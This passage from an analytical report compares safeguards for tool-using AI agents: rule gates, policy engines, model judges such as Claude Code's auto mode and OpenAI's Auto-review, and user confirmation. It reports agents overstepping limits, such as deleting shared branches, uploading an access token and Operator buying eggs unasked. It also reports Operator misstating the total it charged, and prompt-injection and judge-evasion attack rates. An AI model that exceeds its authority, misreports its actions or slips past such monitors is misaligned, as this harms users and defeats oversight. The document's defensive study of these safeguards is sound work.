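Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, counted 18 validation checks in the airline tools and 32 in the retail tools, although the airline's policy is more complicated. A retail action usually depends on a single status field, whereas an airline cancellation depends on four alternative conditions involving the cabin, booking time, insurance and flights. Cao hypothesizes that developers leave complicated policies out of their tools because those policies are hard to encode. Two domains are too few to establish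 this, but it is consistent with a warning in the airline's policy document that the interface doesn't check the cancellation rules.

Reddy and colleagues suggest writing the policy into the tool itself as an alternative to a gate. AWS, in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, replies that such checks are robust but become hard to audit when scattered across many tools. Some tools should also stay permissive so that staff can make exceptions. A supervisor at the airline may have authority to waive a fare rule, which she couldn't do if the tool refused everyone. A gate in front of the assistant restricts it without taking that discretion away from staff. When no one needs an exception, putting the rule in the tool is simpler and also covers callers that don't go through the gate.

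### Four gates on 50 airline tasks

Reddy and colleagues ran the most direct test of gates. They ran each of the 50 τ²-bench airline tasks with corrected answers five times, with and without four gates. The assistant ran on gpt-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, both at temperature zero. Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

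The gates raised the number of successful runs from 74 to 105 out of 250, or from 29.6% to 42.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new random seeds per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the assistant considerably more consistent, raising its pass^5 from 8.0% to 26.0%.

The improvement appeared mainly on tasks where the gates blocked something, as expected if the gates caused it. On the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a change that could be due to chance.

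The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues audited the four and a fifth candidate that they left out of the main test. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the rejected call, and they measured how removing each gate from the set of five changed average success.

| Gate | What it blocks | Rejections | Correct | Success when removed |
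|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | Cancellations the fare rules forbid | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | Changes to a record the assistant hasn't looked up | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | Wrongly priced or removed bags | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy (left out of the main test) | Not described | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 |

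Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the 12-point gain. Its perfect record over 161 rejections supports this, as does its being the only gate whose removal lowered success. But removing it lowered success by only 2 points, and the drop should have been larger if the gate produced nearly all of the gain. The removal figures are therefore better evidence for the ranking of the gates than for the size of their effects.

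Of the 42 calls that the baggage gate blocked, it should have allowed 40. It made the same mistake every time, so the error was easy to find in an audit but did harm until somebody looked. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing rules much as programmers test other code. A developer can check that the tests cover every rule, and can also deliberately break a rule to see whether any test fails.

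Two tasks show the benefit and the limits of rejecting forbidden calls. In task 48, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Assistants with gates solved it in all 16 runs across two models, while assistants without them solved it at most once in 16. Repeating the rule in the prompt wouldn't help much, because the customer has misled the model about the booking rather than the policy. In task 39, the gate repeatedly blocked a forbidden call, but the assistant never found an acceptable alternative and failed all five runs.

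### Where the gates added nothing

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates in two places where they expected no benefit. The first was a set of eight retail tasks whose tools already enforce most of the relevant rules. Successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The difference could be chance, but most of it comes from a bug that made the gates block corrected retries the tools would have accepted. The second was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a general test of tool use, where a gate that checked whether requested functions existed never fired in 200 entries. Mistakes in that test mostly involve calls in the wrong order, and bad calls usually return an error.

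They then ran the airline tasks with gpt-5.2, a much stronger model. With the gates, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, a gain of 10.4 points with an interval from 0.4 to 20.8. The gates fired in 43 of 250 runs, so this model also attempted forbidden changes. On three tasks where the gates fired, the assistant did worse than without them. Nobody has replicated this result, and the interval's lower bound is close to zero, so it is weak evidence of how much stronger models benefit. The gate firings are better evidence that a stronger model can still break the rules.

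The experiment's main weakness is its narrow range. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the same policy that governs the test tasks, and they replicated the result with new seeds but not new tasks. They looked for a second benchmark with permissive tools, rules that code can check, and tasks that encourage the model to break those rules, but found none. They also didn't test whether better prompting would have fixed the failures in which no customer lied. Because a rejection message explains what was wrong, some of the gain may come from the explanation rather than the block.

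Yu, Kim and Choi's *NOMOS* (2026) provides separate evidence from other models. Its gates use rules that software derived from the written policy, which brings problems of its own. For an airline assistant running on a 26-billion-parameter open model, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the total number of state-changing calls fell from 353 to 116. Customers apparently still got what they needed, since the assistant was significantly more likely to succeed in two, three or four attempts in a row. This matters because an assistant could also avoid violations by making no changes at all. With Llama-3.3-70B, violations fell from 86.9% of 413 state-changing calls to 7.1% of 28, and success improved too.

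Yu and colleagues also found a benefit in retail, where violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of state-changing calls. The apparent conflict with the retail control arises because the two tests measured different things. The retail policy requires an explicit "yes" from the customer before any change. Yu and colleagues count a missing confirmation as a violation, but the benchmark's score doesn't depend on whether the assistant obtained one. When they apply a more lenient reading of the confirmation rule, the reduction shrinks from 4.5-fold to 2.6-fold. A retail tool can therefore enforce the rules about an order's status without enforcing the confirmation rule.

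### Permissions, caps and policy engines

A developer has to decide what happens when the gate itself breaks, for example when a reservation has no booking time and the comparison in the cancellation gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open, meaning the software logs the error and lets the call run, so that a bug in the gate doesn't block legitimate work. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a broken mechanism should refuse instead, because refusals soon produce complaints and somebody fixes the fault, whereas wrongly allowed actions may go unnoticed in normal use. Failing open was reasonable for measuring the effect of correct gates. An airline's gate, however, should fail closed and hand the customer to a member of staff, because a refused cancellation delays the customer, while a wrongly permitted one may be hard to undo.

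The same principle supports default denial, where a tool call runs only if some rule permits it. The first line of the cancellation gate instead allows every tool it has no rule for. This is fine if other gates cover those tools. But if a developer adds a tool for transferring loyalty points and forgets to write its gate, the assistant can use it without limits. Under default denial, the assistant can't use the tool until somebody writes a rule for it, and the first attempt to use it exposes the mistake.

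Credentials set a limit below the level of individual tools. AWS and SANS recommend giving each assistant its own identity with temporary, narrow permissions, instead of a shared account that can reach everything. If a customer can't open a record through the airline's website, an assistant acting for her shouldn't be able to open it. The database can enforce this by returning only reservations that belong to the logged-in customer, even if the gate on a particular tool is missing or wrong. Narrow permissions also limit actions that bypass a gated tool. An assistant that can run arbitrary database commands can change a reservation's status without calling `cancel_reservation`, and a gate on that tool won't stop it.

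Caps limit how much damage permitted actions can do. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* treats a limit on the number of calls as a security control as well as a way to save money, because an assistant stuck in a loop can repeat a harmful call many times before anyone responds. A cap on each refund isn't enough by itself, since ten refunds of $400 would all pass a $500 limit and total $4,000. A daily cap requires code that keeps a running total and reserves each amount before the refund runs. Otherwise, two simultaneous requests could both pass against the same old total.

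Operators with many tools often keep their rules in a policy engine, a program that takes a request and a set of rules and returns a decision. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, blocks everything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. If one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old, the engine blocks a $100 refund on an order that old, regardless of which rule it reads first. AWS's service also hides any tool that the rules would always deny, so the model never receives that tool's description.

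Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between decisions, which makes it less expressive than a general programming language but allows software to prove things about its rules. In one of AWS's examples, the analysis flags a rule that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", because no request could satisfy it. In another, somebody adds a condition to the exception in a discount rule. This narrows the exception, so the rule permits more, even though the edit looks stricter. The new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one blocked.

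Open Policy Agent, the engine that Oracle's engineers use, is a general-purpose alternative with its own language, Rego. According to the tianpan.co blog post *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026), Rego takes longer to learn, and rules that sound simple in English can take a while to write in it. The engine makes each decision in well under a millisecond, according to the same post, and Yu and colleagues' gates take microseconds, so both are fast enough to check every call.

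Any of these engines can make a wrong decision if it is given wrong data. AWS distinguishes facts from a customer's signed login, such as her membership tier, from values the model writes into the call, such as an order quantity. If the cancellation gate took the booking time from the model's arguments, the lie in task 48 would work. The operator's code therefore has to fetch the reservation from the database and pass it to the engine.

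### Rules that the database can't decide

Critics of gates point out that many rules depend on what words mean or on what happened earlier, neither of which appears in a single tool call. The airline allows compensation only for a customer who complains, and only after the assistant has confirmed the facts. A gate can look up whether a flight was late, but it can't distinguish a complaint from a question. The retail policy forbids subjective recommendations, which an assistant can make without calling a tool.

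The part of this objection about earlier events is easier to answer, because code can record those events. Reddy and colleagues' read-before-write gate only needs a list of the records that the assistant has opened. *NOMOS* builds its facts from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the model's own claims. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tracks which messages and results influenced each proposed action, so a rule can require an approval somewhere in that history. Such monitors are more complicated than a ten-line function, and someone still has to foresee which sequences matter. Cao describes assistants that upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change its flights, which the policy neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids. The cancellation gate above has a similar gap, because a customer who upgrades to business class can then cancel.

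Keeping more records doesn't settle questions of meaning, and a simple rule used in place of a judgement can allow harmful actions as well as block legitimate ones. In a banking test, *NOMOS* applied a rule that the assistant may pay only people whom the user named or who appear in past transactions. The rule refused every payment to the attacker's account. It also refused a legitimate payment when a user asked the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, because the payee's account number appeared only in that file. With no attack under way, the assistant completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks with the gate on and 79.2% with it off, but with only 16 tasks the difference isn't statistically significant.

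Supporters reply that a gate should cover only what can be decided from the recorded state. Reddy and colleagues exclude policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement, and AWS advises using fixed checks "when the condition can be expressed as a rule" and a model's judgement for some of the rest. This is a good answer as long as operators remember that they have encoded only part of the policy. The cancellation gate can guarantee that nobody without insurance cancels a week-old economy ticket unless the airline has cancelled a flight. It can't establish whether an insured customer is ill, so the operator has to ask for a doctor's note, accept the customer's word or have a person or model judge the conversation.

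## The case for a second model as judge

Judging whether a customer is ill, or whether "fine, go ahead then" counts as consent, requires understanding what people mean. Supporters of model judges argue that only another model can do this at scale, since an operator can't have staff read thousands of conversations a day before the assistant answers or acts. Most developers of such judges want to use them alongside fixed rules and accept that a judge will sometimes be wrong.

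### Judging replies

A wrong reply can cost an operator money even if the assistant has no tools. In November 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay $812.02.

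Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, though a language model could easily make the same mistake. The reply was polite, relevant and well formed, but it was wrong because it contradicted another page. A check can only discover the contradiction by comparing what the two texts mean.

Early text guardrails had other purposes. Llama Guard, from 2023, is a language model that sorts messages into a fixed list of harmful categories. A developer can run it on the user's message, the assistant's reply, or both. Bad advice about bereavement fares isn't harmful in that sense and would probably pass. NeMo Guardrails, also from 2023, lets developers script dialogues in a language called Colang. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that NeMo Guardrails reads the conversation but follows the script, so it can't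 apply a written policy to a case that nobody scripted. The system in *PolicyGuard* builds on Llama Guard's approach but gives the judge the operator's policy and the whole conversation. A judge for Air Canada's replies would similarly have needed the bereavement page along with the draft answer.

An operator can check a reply against several rules in a single model call or make a separate call for each rule. The developers of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant for questions about British government services, faced this choice after testers provoked bad answers that the team didn't think it could prevent with prompting. *Output guardrails* (2024), the team's record of its decision, lists the trade-offs. Separate calls show which rule an answer broke, but they use up the provider's rate limits. A single call is faster and cheaper, but its long prompt may lead to mistakes. The team also considered training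 its own model, which would have needed a large set of examples. With a pilot approaching, it chose a single call to GPT-4o, which had been accurate in testing. It planned to pay particular attention to false positives, since it could accept some bad answers getting through in a closed pilot.

Separate checks can also block more good answers. If five independent checks each wrongly block 1% of good answers, together they block 4.9%. But if a single check covers all five rules, one misreading of the prompt can affect the results for all of them.

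### Why a judge of actions needs the conversation

Fixed checks have the same problem with programmers' rules as with the airline's policy. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) measured what share of the security rules programmers had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, could be enforced by a built-in permission setting. An automatic classifier estimated 16.6%, and human labels showed that this was too high. For instance, "Never commit secrets" depends on what is in a file, while a permission pattern matches only things like commands and file paths.

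Kang and colleagues found something similar in customer service. Of 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy, 29 depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. They also prove a limit for checks that see only the proposed call. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. If squared error measures a check's accuracy, the best check that sees only A has a larger expected error than the best check that sees both. The difference is

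E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

which is the average variance of p across the histories that lead to the same call. Suppose an assistant makes identical cancellation calls, half of them after the customer has said yes and half without asking. Then p is 1 for half the calls and 0 for the rest, the variance is 0.25, and a check that sees only the call can do no better than guess.

This result doesn't rule out code that keeps a record of the conversation, but that code still has to recognise when a customer has agreed. Kang and colleagues note that PCAS, a rule engine with access to the messages, searches them for keywords from a hand-made list, so it misses agreement expressed in other words.

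### How Claude Code's auto mode worked at first

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked before most of these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes having a model decide instead, for users who had grown tired of approving requests or had switched the checks off. Anthropic wanted to prevent incidents like those in its log, in which the assistant had deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster, and tried to alter a production database. Anthropic calls such actions overeager because the assistant was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

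In the first version, each action went through these steps:

1. Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and actions on the user's own allowlist. It ignores allowlist entries that would let the assistant run almost any program, such as blanket permission for Python.
2. Code allows edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can review them through version control.
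3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge answers yes or no in a single token, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
4. If the answer is to block, the same model gets the same input again and reasons before deciding.
5. If it still decides to block, the action doesn't run, and the assistant receives the reason and looks for a safer way.

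The software stopped the assistant after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, and asked the user how to proceed. In scripted runs, where there was no user, it ended the process.

The judge received only the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls. Anthropic withheld the assistant's explanations because they might persuade the judge, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. It withheld tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive that way, and a separate check scanned those results before the assistant read them. When Anthropic added the explanations and results back, the judge did worse on overeager actions. Giving the judge only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

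With this design, if the assistant cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the judge can't tell whether the assistant looked it up or invented it.

### Error rates and base rates

Anthropic published these results for the first version:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
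| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the judge to catch.

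In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might ask the assistant to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the judge would accept this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the branch's history, even though the user never mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, the judge treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried changing the prompt but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

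Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are harmful. At these rates, the judge blocks about 8 of them, along with about 40 (0.4%) of the 9,990 harmless calls, so about five in six blocked calls are harmless. The fast filter alone would block about 9 harmful calls and 849 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning step therefore lets through about one more harmful call but avoids roughly 800 wrong blocks. This tradeoff is reasonable when a wrong block leads to one retry, as it usually does in auto mode. An operator whose assistant can make irreversible payments might prefer the fast filter alone.

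The rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks that deliberately left the scope or risk of an action unclear, and 81.0% of the harmful actions got through. This was partly because changes to project files skip the judge, and these made up 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something. For example, when the usual command was unavailable, assistants edited the underlying files directly. But even among the 160 actions it did check, the judge missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

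Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because the tasks are so different. They are right, but a programmer who gives vague instructions shouldn't expect a miss rate near 17%.

Auto mode also treats the user as the person who can authorise actions. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of several defences, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's own message contained the instruction to make it. That is sensible for a programmer working on her own files. But an airline's customer can't authorise an exception to the fare rules, so the airline's judge has to be given the policy as well as the customer's request.

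### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks network access and changes outside the project. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. In April 2026 OpenAI added a second model that decides on requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran in the sandbox, and the second model approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way after four of the seven refusals, so only three actions needed a person.

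OpenAI gives its reviewer more to read than Anthropic gives its judge. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically gets the assistant's visible messages and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up. This lets it trace where a value came from, but it also reads the material in which attackers hide instructions. The software interrupts the assistant after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a single retry of one exact action, though the reviewer may still refuse it.

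Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic measured auto mode's 83% on real incidents, so the higher figure isn't evidence that Auto-review performs better.

Trajectory Labs tested auto mode and Auto-review against planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and describes it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This difference mostly reflects the models, because attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a judge. The test is more informative about Auto-review, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with the checks off. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

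### Changes by late 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team customers. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, after a study in which it caught more dangerous commands than human testers did. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. Scripted runs still started with manual approval, as did sessions in organisations using a special configuration for US health-privacy law.

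The judge now has more information. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that the default judge is Claude Sonnet 5 and that the judge also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. When a command might discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the judge. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a page on a personal site, Anthropic's servers took over the review by default on 19 September. If the server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks it.

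Anthropic has also tightened its definition of consent. To override a block, the user must now name both the action and whatever makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, remain blocked even if the user asks for them. These rules address the errors that caused most of the early misses, but a model still has to apply them.

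Other rules have become looser. The original version blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch, and the current one allows it if the content passes the other rules. Most edits inside the project still skip the judge, so the gap that Ji and colleagues found is at least partly open. A user can set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the judge will enforce it. But the software condenses long conversations and may drop that message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

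Outside testing led to some of these changes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more context. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

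### Judges that apply a company's policy

PolicyGuard, the system from Kang and colleagues, is closer to what an airline needs. Before any call that changes the database, a judge reads the policy, the conversation (including tool results), and a checklist for that tool that another model wrote from the policy. It marks each requirement as met or not met. If any requirement is not met, it blocks the call and gives the assistant a next step, such as offering insurance. Its instructions are to trust tool results over the customer's claims. Unlike Claude Code's judge, it needs those results, because they contain the booking time and the fare.

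Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, a set of automatically generated code checks that see only the call's arguments. These are the pass^4 scores on the 50 airline tasks:

| Assistant's model | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The gain is statistically significant for the three models together, though not for each separately. ToolGuard did badly because it blocked too many legitimate changes. A gate written and audited by hand may not have this problem.

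With GPT 5.4, the whole improvement came from refusing forbidden requests. The judge raised the share of those tasks that the assistant handled correctly in all four runs from 75% to 100%, but the score on tasks that required a change stayed at 19%. In retail and telecom, the overall gains were about one point. A further test, without the checklist, confirmed that the judge relies on the conversation. The assistant completed 26% of runs that required a change when the judge could see what the customer and assistant had said, and none of 104 when it couldn't.

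PolicyGuard checks only tool calls that change something, so it wouldn't stop an assistant from promising a refund that the policy forbids, the kind of mistake Air Canada's chatbot made. The same group's later system, *PolicyGuide* (2026), runs the judge before the assistant answers each customer message and uses code to track the state of each request.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check whatever the database records can settle, and a small model called Kev as the judge of the rest. Kev answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for this cancellation, and gives each answer a probability. A requirement counts as unmet only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. With one run per task, GPT-4.1 as the airline assistant succeeded on 50% of tasks without checks, 57% with Kev alone, 68% with code alone and 72% with both. Most of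 the benefit came from code, at least on this policy.

The same experiments show that an assistant may improve just because it gets a second try. Sending back every change once, without judging it, did not help GPT-4.1 but helped gpt-oss-120b, an open model, as much as the full system did. The questions covered only the policy, not the customer's request, and 42 of 101 incorrect calls in a labelled sample broke none of the rules they checked.

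### When the judge makes the same mistake

Critics object that a judge may share the assistant's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model. If two checks each miss 17% of harmful actions, only about 3% get past both when their errors are independent, but 17% do when both checks miss the same actions. Auto mode's consent errors look like shared mistakes, because the assistant and the judge both read too much permission into the same sentence. *Think Before You Act* also cites Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who found that the errors of Jev, a model similar to Kev, overlapped with those of ordinary language-model judges.

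A separate judge can help even if it runs on the same model as the assistant. In tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT 5.4's pass^4 rose from 46% to 50% when it reviewed its own calls with the policy and checklist, and to 58% when a separate GPT 5.4 judge reviewed them. Trębacz and colleagues suggest a possible reason. The main assistant is trying to finish a task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle.

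In *Think Before You Act*, using a different model as judge didn't clearly help. A GPT-4.1 assistant succeeded in 67% of runs when GPT-4.1 was also the judge, and in 63% to 72% with six other judges. This is weak evidence because code did much of the checking. An operator can test its own assistant and judge by having people label a sample of past actions, then counting how many of the assistant's errors the judge accepts.

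A judge can also be misled. Testers got Auto-review to approve commands that it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. They add that an assistant hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Operators can limit the damage by letting the judge block calls that the fixed rules allow, but not approve calls that the rules forbid. Claude Code's deny rules work this way and apply in every mode.

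### Delay and money

Each separate call to a judge makes the assistant wait. Auto mode reduces the delay by not sending file reads and most edits to the judge. Its reasoning step can also reuse most of the computation from the fast filter. In August, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the judge. On Enterprise and developer accounts, separate calls to the judge still count towards usage.

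For airline tasks, *Think Before You Act* estimates that GPT-4.1 as judge costs 2.3 cents per task, compared with 0.17 cents for the largest version of Kev and 0.03 cents for the smallest. At 100,000 tasks a month, that comes to $2,310, $170 and $30. The smaller, cheaper versions of Kev often did better than the largest on telecom tasks, though many of the airline inputs were longer than their developer had validated them for. In Kang and colleagues' test, switching the judge from GPT 5.4 to GPT 5.4-mini cut the total cost per run by about 13% but halved the gain in pass^4, from 12 points to 6.

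PolicyGuard makes conversations longer, which customers may notice more than the airline notices the added cost. On tasks that required a change, it added about four turns to GPT 5.4's average of 19, because the assistant had to go back for confirmations and details it had skipped.

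## The case for leaving the decision to the user

A judge that reads the whole conversation still has to infer what the customer wants, whereas the assistant could ask her. Supporters of confirmation, in which the user approves a specific action or plan before it runs, argue that only the user knows what she meant and that she usually bears the consequences. If a customer has two trips to Houston and asks to cancel "the Houston flight", a gate can check that the fare rules allow either cancellation, but it can't determine which trip she means.

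Wang, Li and Tian (2026) make this argument most fully in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. A model judge compares each action with the user's request, but users word requests loosely, so the judge works from an imprecise standard. A better model doesn't solve this if only the user has the missing information. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which letting assistants ask clarifying questions raised task success by up to 74% compared with no interaction. They add that planted text which misleads an assistant may also mislead its judge. A user who approves an action states her intention directly, so no model has to guess it.

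They also cite commercial practice. Of 21 products they surveyed in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the assistant was running, and none relied on a model to check each action against the user's intent. That count is out of date, because Auto mode and Auto-review both do something close to such a check, and Anthropic has since made auto mode the default. The argument from missing information doesn't depend on what companies sell, and it still holds.

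The case for leaving the decision to the user applies only to the user's own intentions. An airline's customer can't waive the fare rules, so the gate that enforces them should run before the assistant asks for her approval. Otherwise she could be asked to approve a cancellation that the gate then rejects. Someone other than the user may also bear the result. If she approves an email that exposes a colleague's medical records, the email harms the colleague, who was never asked.

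### The eggs that Operator bought

A February 2025 incident with OpenAI's Operator, an assistant that worked in its own web browser, shows the harm a missed confirmation can do. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post journalist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. In his account, which the NZ Herald republished, he gave Operator his address and logged it in to grocery services. He didn't consider that this let it use the credit cards saved in those accounts.

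Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved its search to Instacart. Fowler walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he got a purchase alert from his credit card app. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and added a delivery fee, a service fee, a priority fee, a bag fee and a tip. The total was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, but Operator reported it as $19.68.

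OpenAI already required Operator to get explicit confirmation for steps such as financial transactions and emails. The company's *Operator System Card* describes this rule and how OpenAI ranked actions by the harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake, and that the company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

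That statement suggests that the model had to decide when to ask, so the safeguard failed when the model made a mistake. Code around the browser could have blocked the final click until Fowler approved it. This is harder than requiring approval for a tool called `buy`, because the code has to recognise which button on an unfamiliar web page places an order. The confirmation would also have needed to show the correct total. Fowler would probably have refused any purchase, since he had only asked for a search, but a user who wanted to buy eggs might have accepted $19.68 and refused $31.43.

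Newer models make this kind of mistake less often. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is significantly less likely to carry out unauthorised transactions or lose data. But newer models will still make some purchases that nobody approved, unless code blocks each purchase until the user confirms it.

### What OpenAI now asks developers to confirm

OpenAI's current guide for assistants that operate a browser or desktop tells developers to get the user's approval before the assistant buys something, sends data, destroys anything or takes another step that she couldn't easily undo. Text on a web page or in a document can't grant permission. The guide refers developers elsewhere for the specific approval requirements. An earlier and more detailed version, OpenAI's *Computer use*, written for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, sorts actions into three levels:

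- The user takes over for the last step of a password change, or to get past a browser's safety warning.
- The assistant asks immediately before it deletes data, completes a payment, sends a message, changes who can access something, or installs newly downloaded software.
- Permission in the original request is enough for logging in to a site the user named, uploading or renaming files, and sending sensitive data if the user approved that particular use.

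Under these rules, an assistant asked to find cheap eggs may not buy them. Even if the user said "buy me a dozen eggs", the assistant would ask for confirmation at the checkout.

The assistant should finish all the safe work first and ask just before the risky step. If it asks at the start whether it may buy eggs, the user has to agree before the price is known. At the checkout, the user can see the shop, the fees and the total. The assistant has to ask earlier when sensitive data is involved, before typing any of it into a form, because OpenAI counts typing as sending. It may group several risky actions into one question only if they are all imminent and well defined.

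### Choosing what the user approves

A developer can ask the user to approve a single tool call, the change it will make, a whole plan, or a permission that covers future actions.

| The user approves | Airline example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Cancel reservation Z7GOZK | Many questions, each without its history |
| A change | Newark to Houston on 28 May: booked → cancelled, refund $240 | Code has to work out the effect before the call runs |
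| A plan | Cancel Friday's flight, book Sunday's, move the bag | A result along the way may make the plan wrong |
| A standing permission | Rebook me whenever the airline cancels a flight | It covers cases that the user never imagined |

For a cancellation, the tool call and the change it makes are nearly the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can be very different for a programming assistant. In one of its examples, a user asks Codex to replace one word in a file, and Codex asks her to approve a compound command with an existence check, an edit and a search. A request to run `python3 setup.py` is shorter but no more informative, because approving it permits whatever the script contains. The user could much more easily judge a question about the effect, such as whether the command may read her SSH key, the file that lets her log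 in to other machines.

Asking the user to approve a whole plan works well when the steps only make sense together. Suppose a customer wants to give up her Friday flight only if she can get a seat on Sunday's. Asking her to approve the cancellation and the new booking separately could leave her with no flight. If the last Sunday seat sells while she is reading the plan, code should stop before cancelling the Friday flight and go back to her with what has changed.

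### Answers, duration and exact arguments

The simplest choice to offer the user is yes or no. OpenAI's sample code for running scripts prints the exact script and runs it only if the user types "yes". Any other answer sends the model a message that the user declined. A bare refusal doesn't give the model a reason, so it helps to let the user correct a detail ("the other Houston trip") or take over. Silence should count as a no, as it does in YoloFS, an experimental file system built by Zhong and colleagues that denies access if the user doesn't answer in time.

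Many products also offer "always allow", which spares the user repeated questions. Wang and colleagues object that these permissions accumulate and that products have no principled way to reduce them. A permission can also be too broad or too narrow. In the word-replacement example, Codex offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would allow edits to any file, while a rule for the exact script would probably never match again. YoloFS instead attaches the answer to a file or folder, so it applies to any command that accesses it. The airline could similarly let a customer approve "seat changes on this trip, up to $30 in total, until departure", which limits the action, the booking, the amount and the time.

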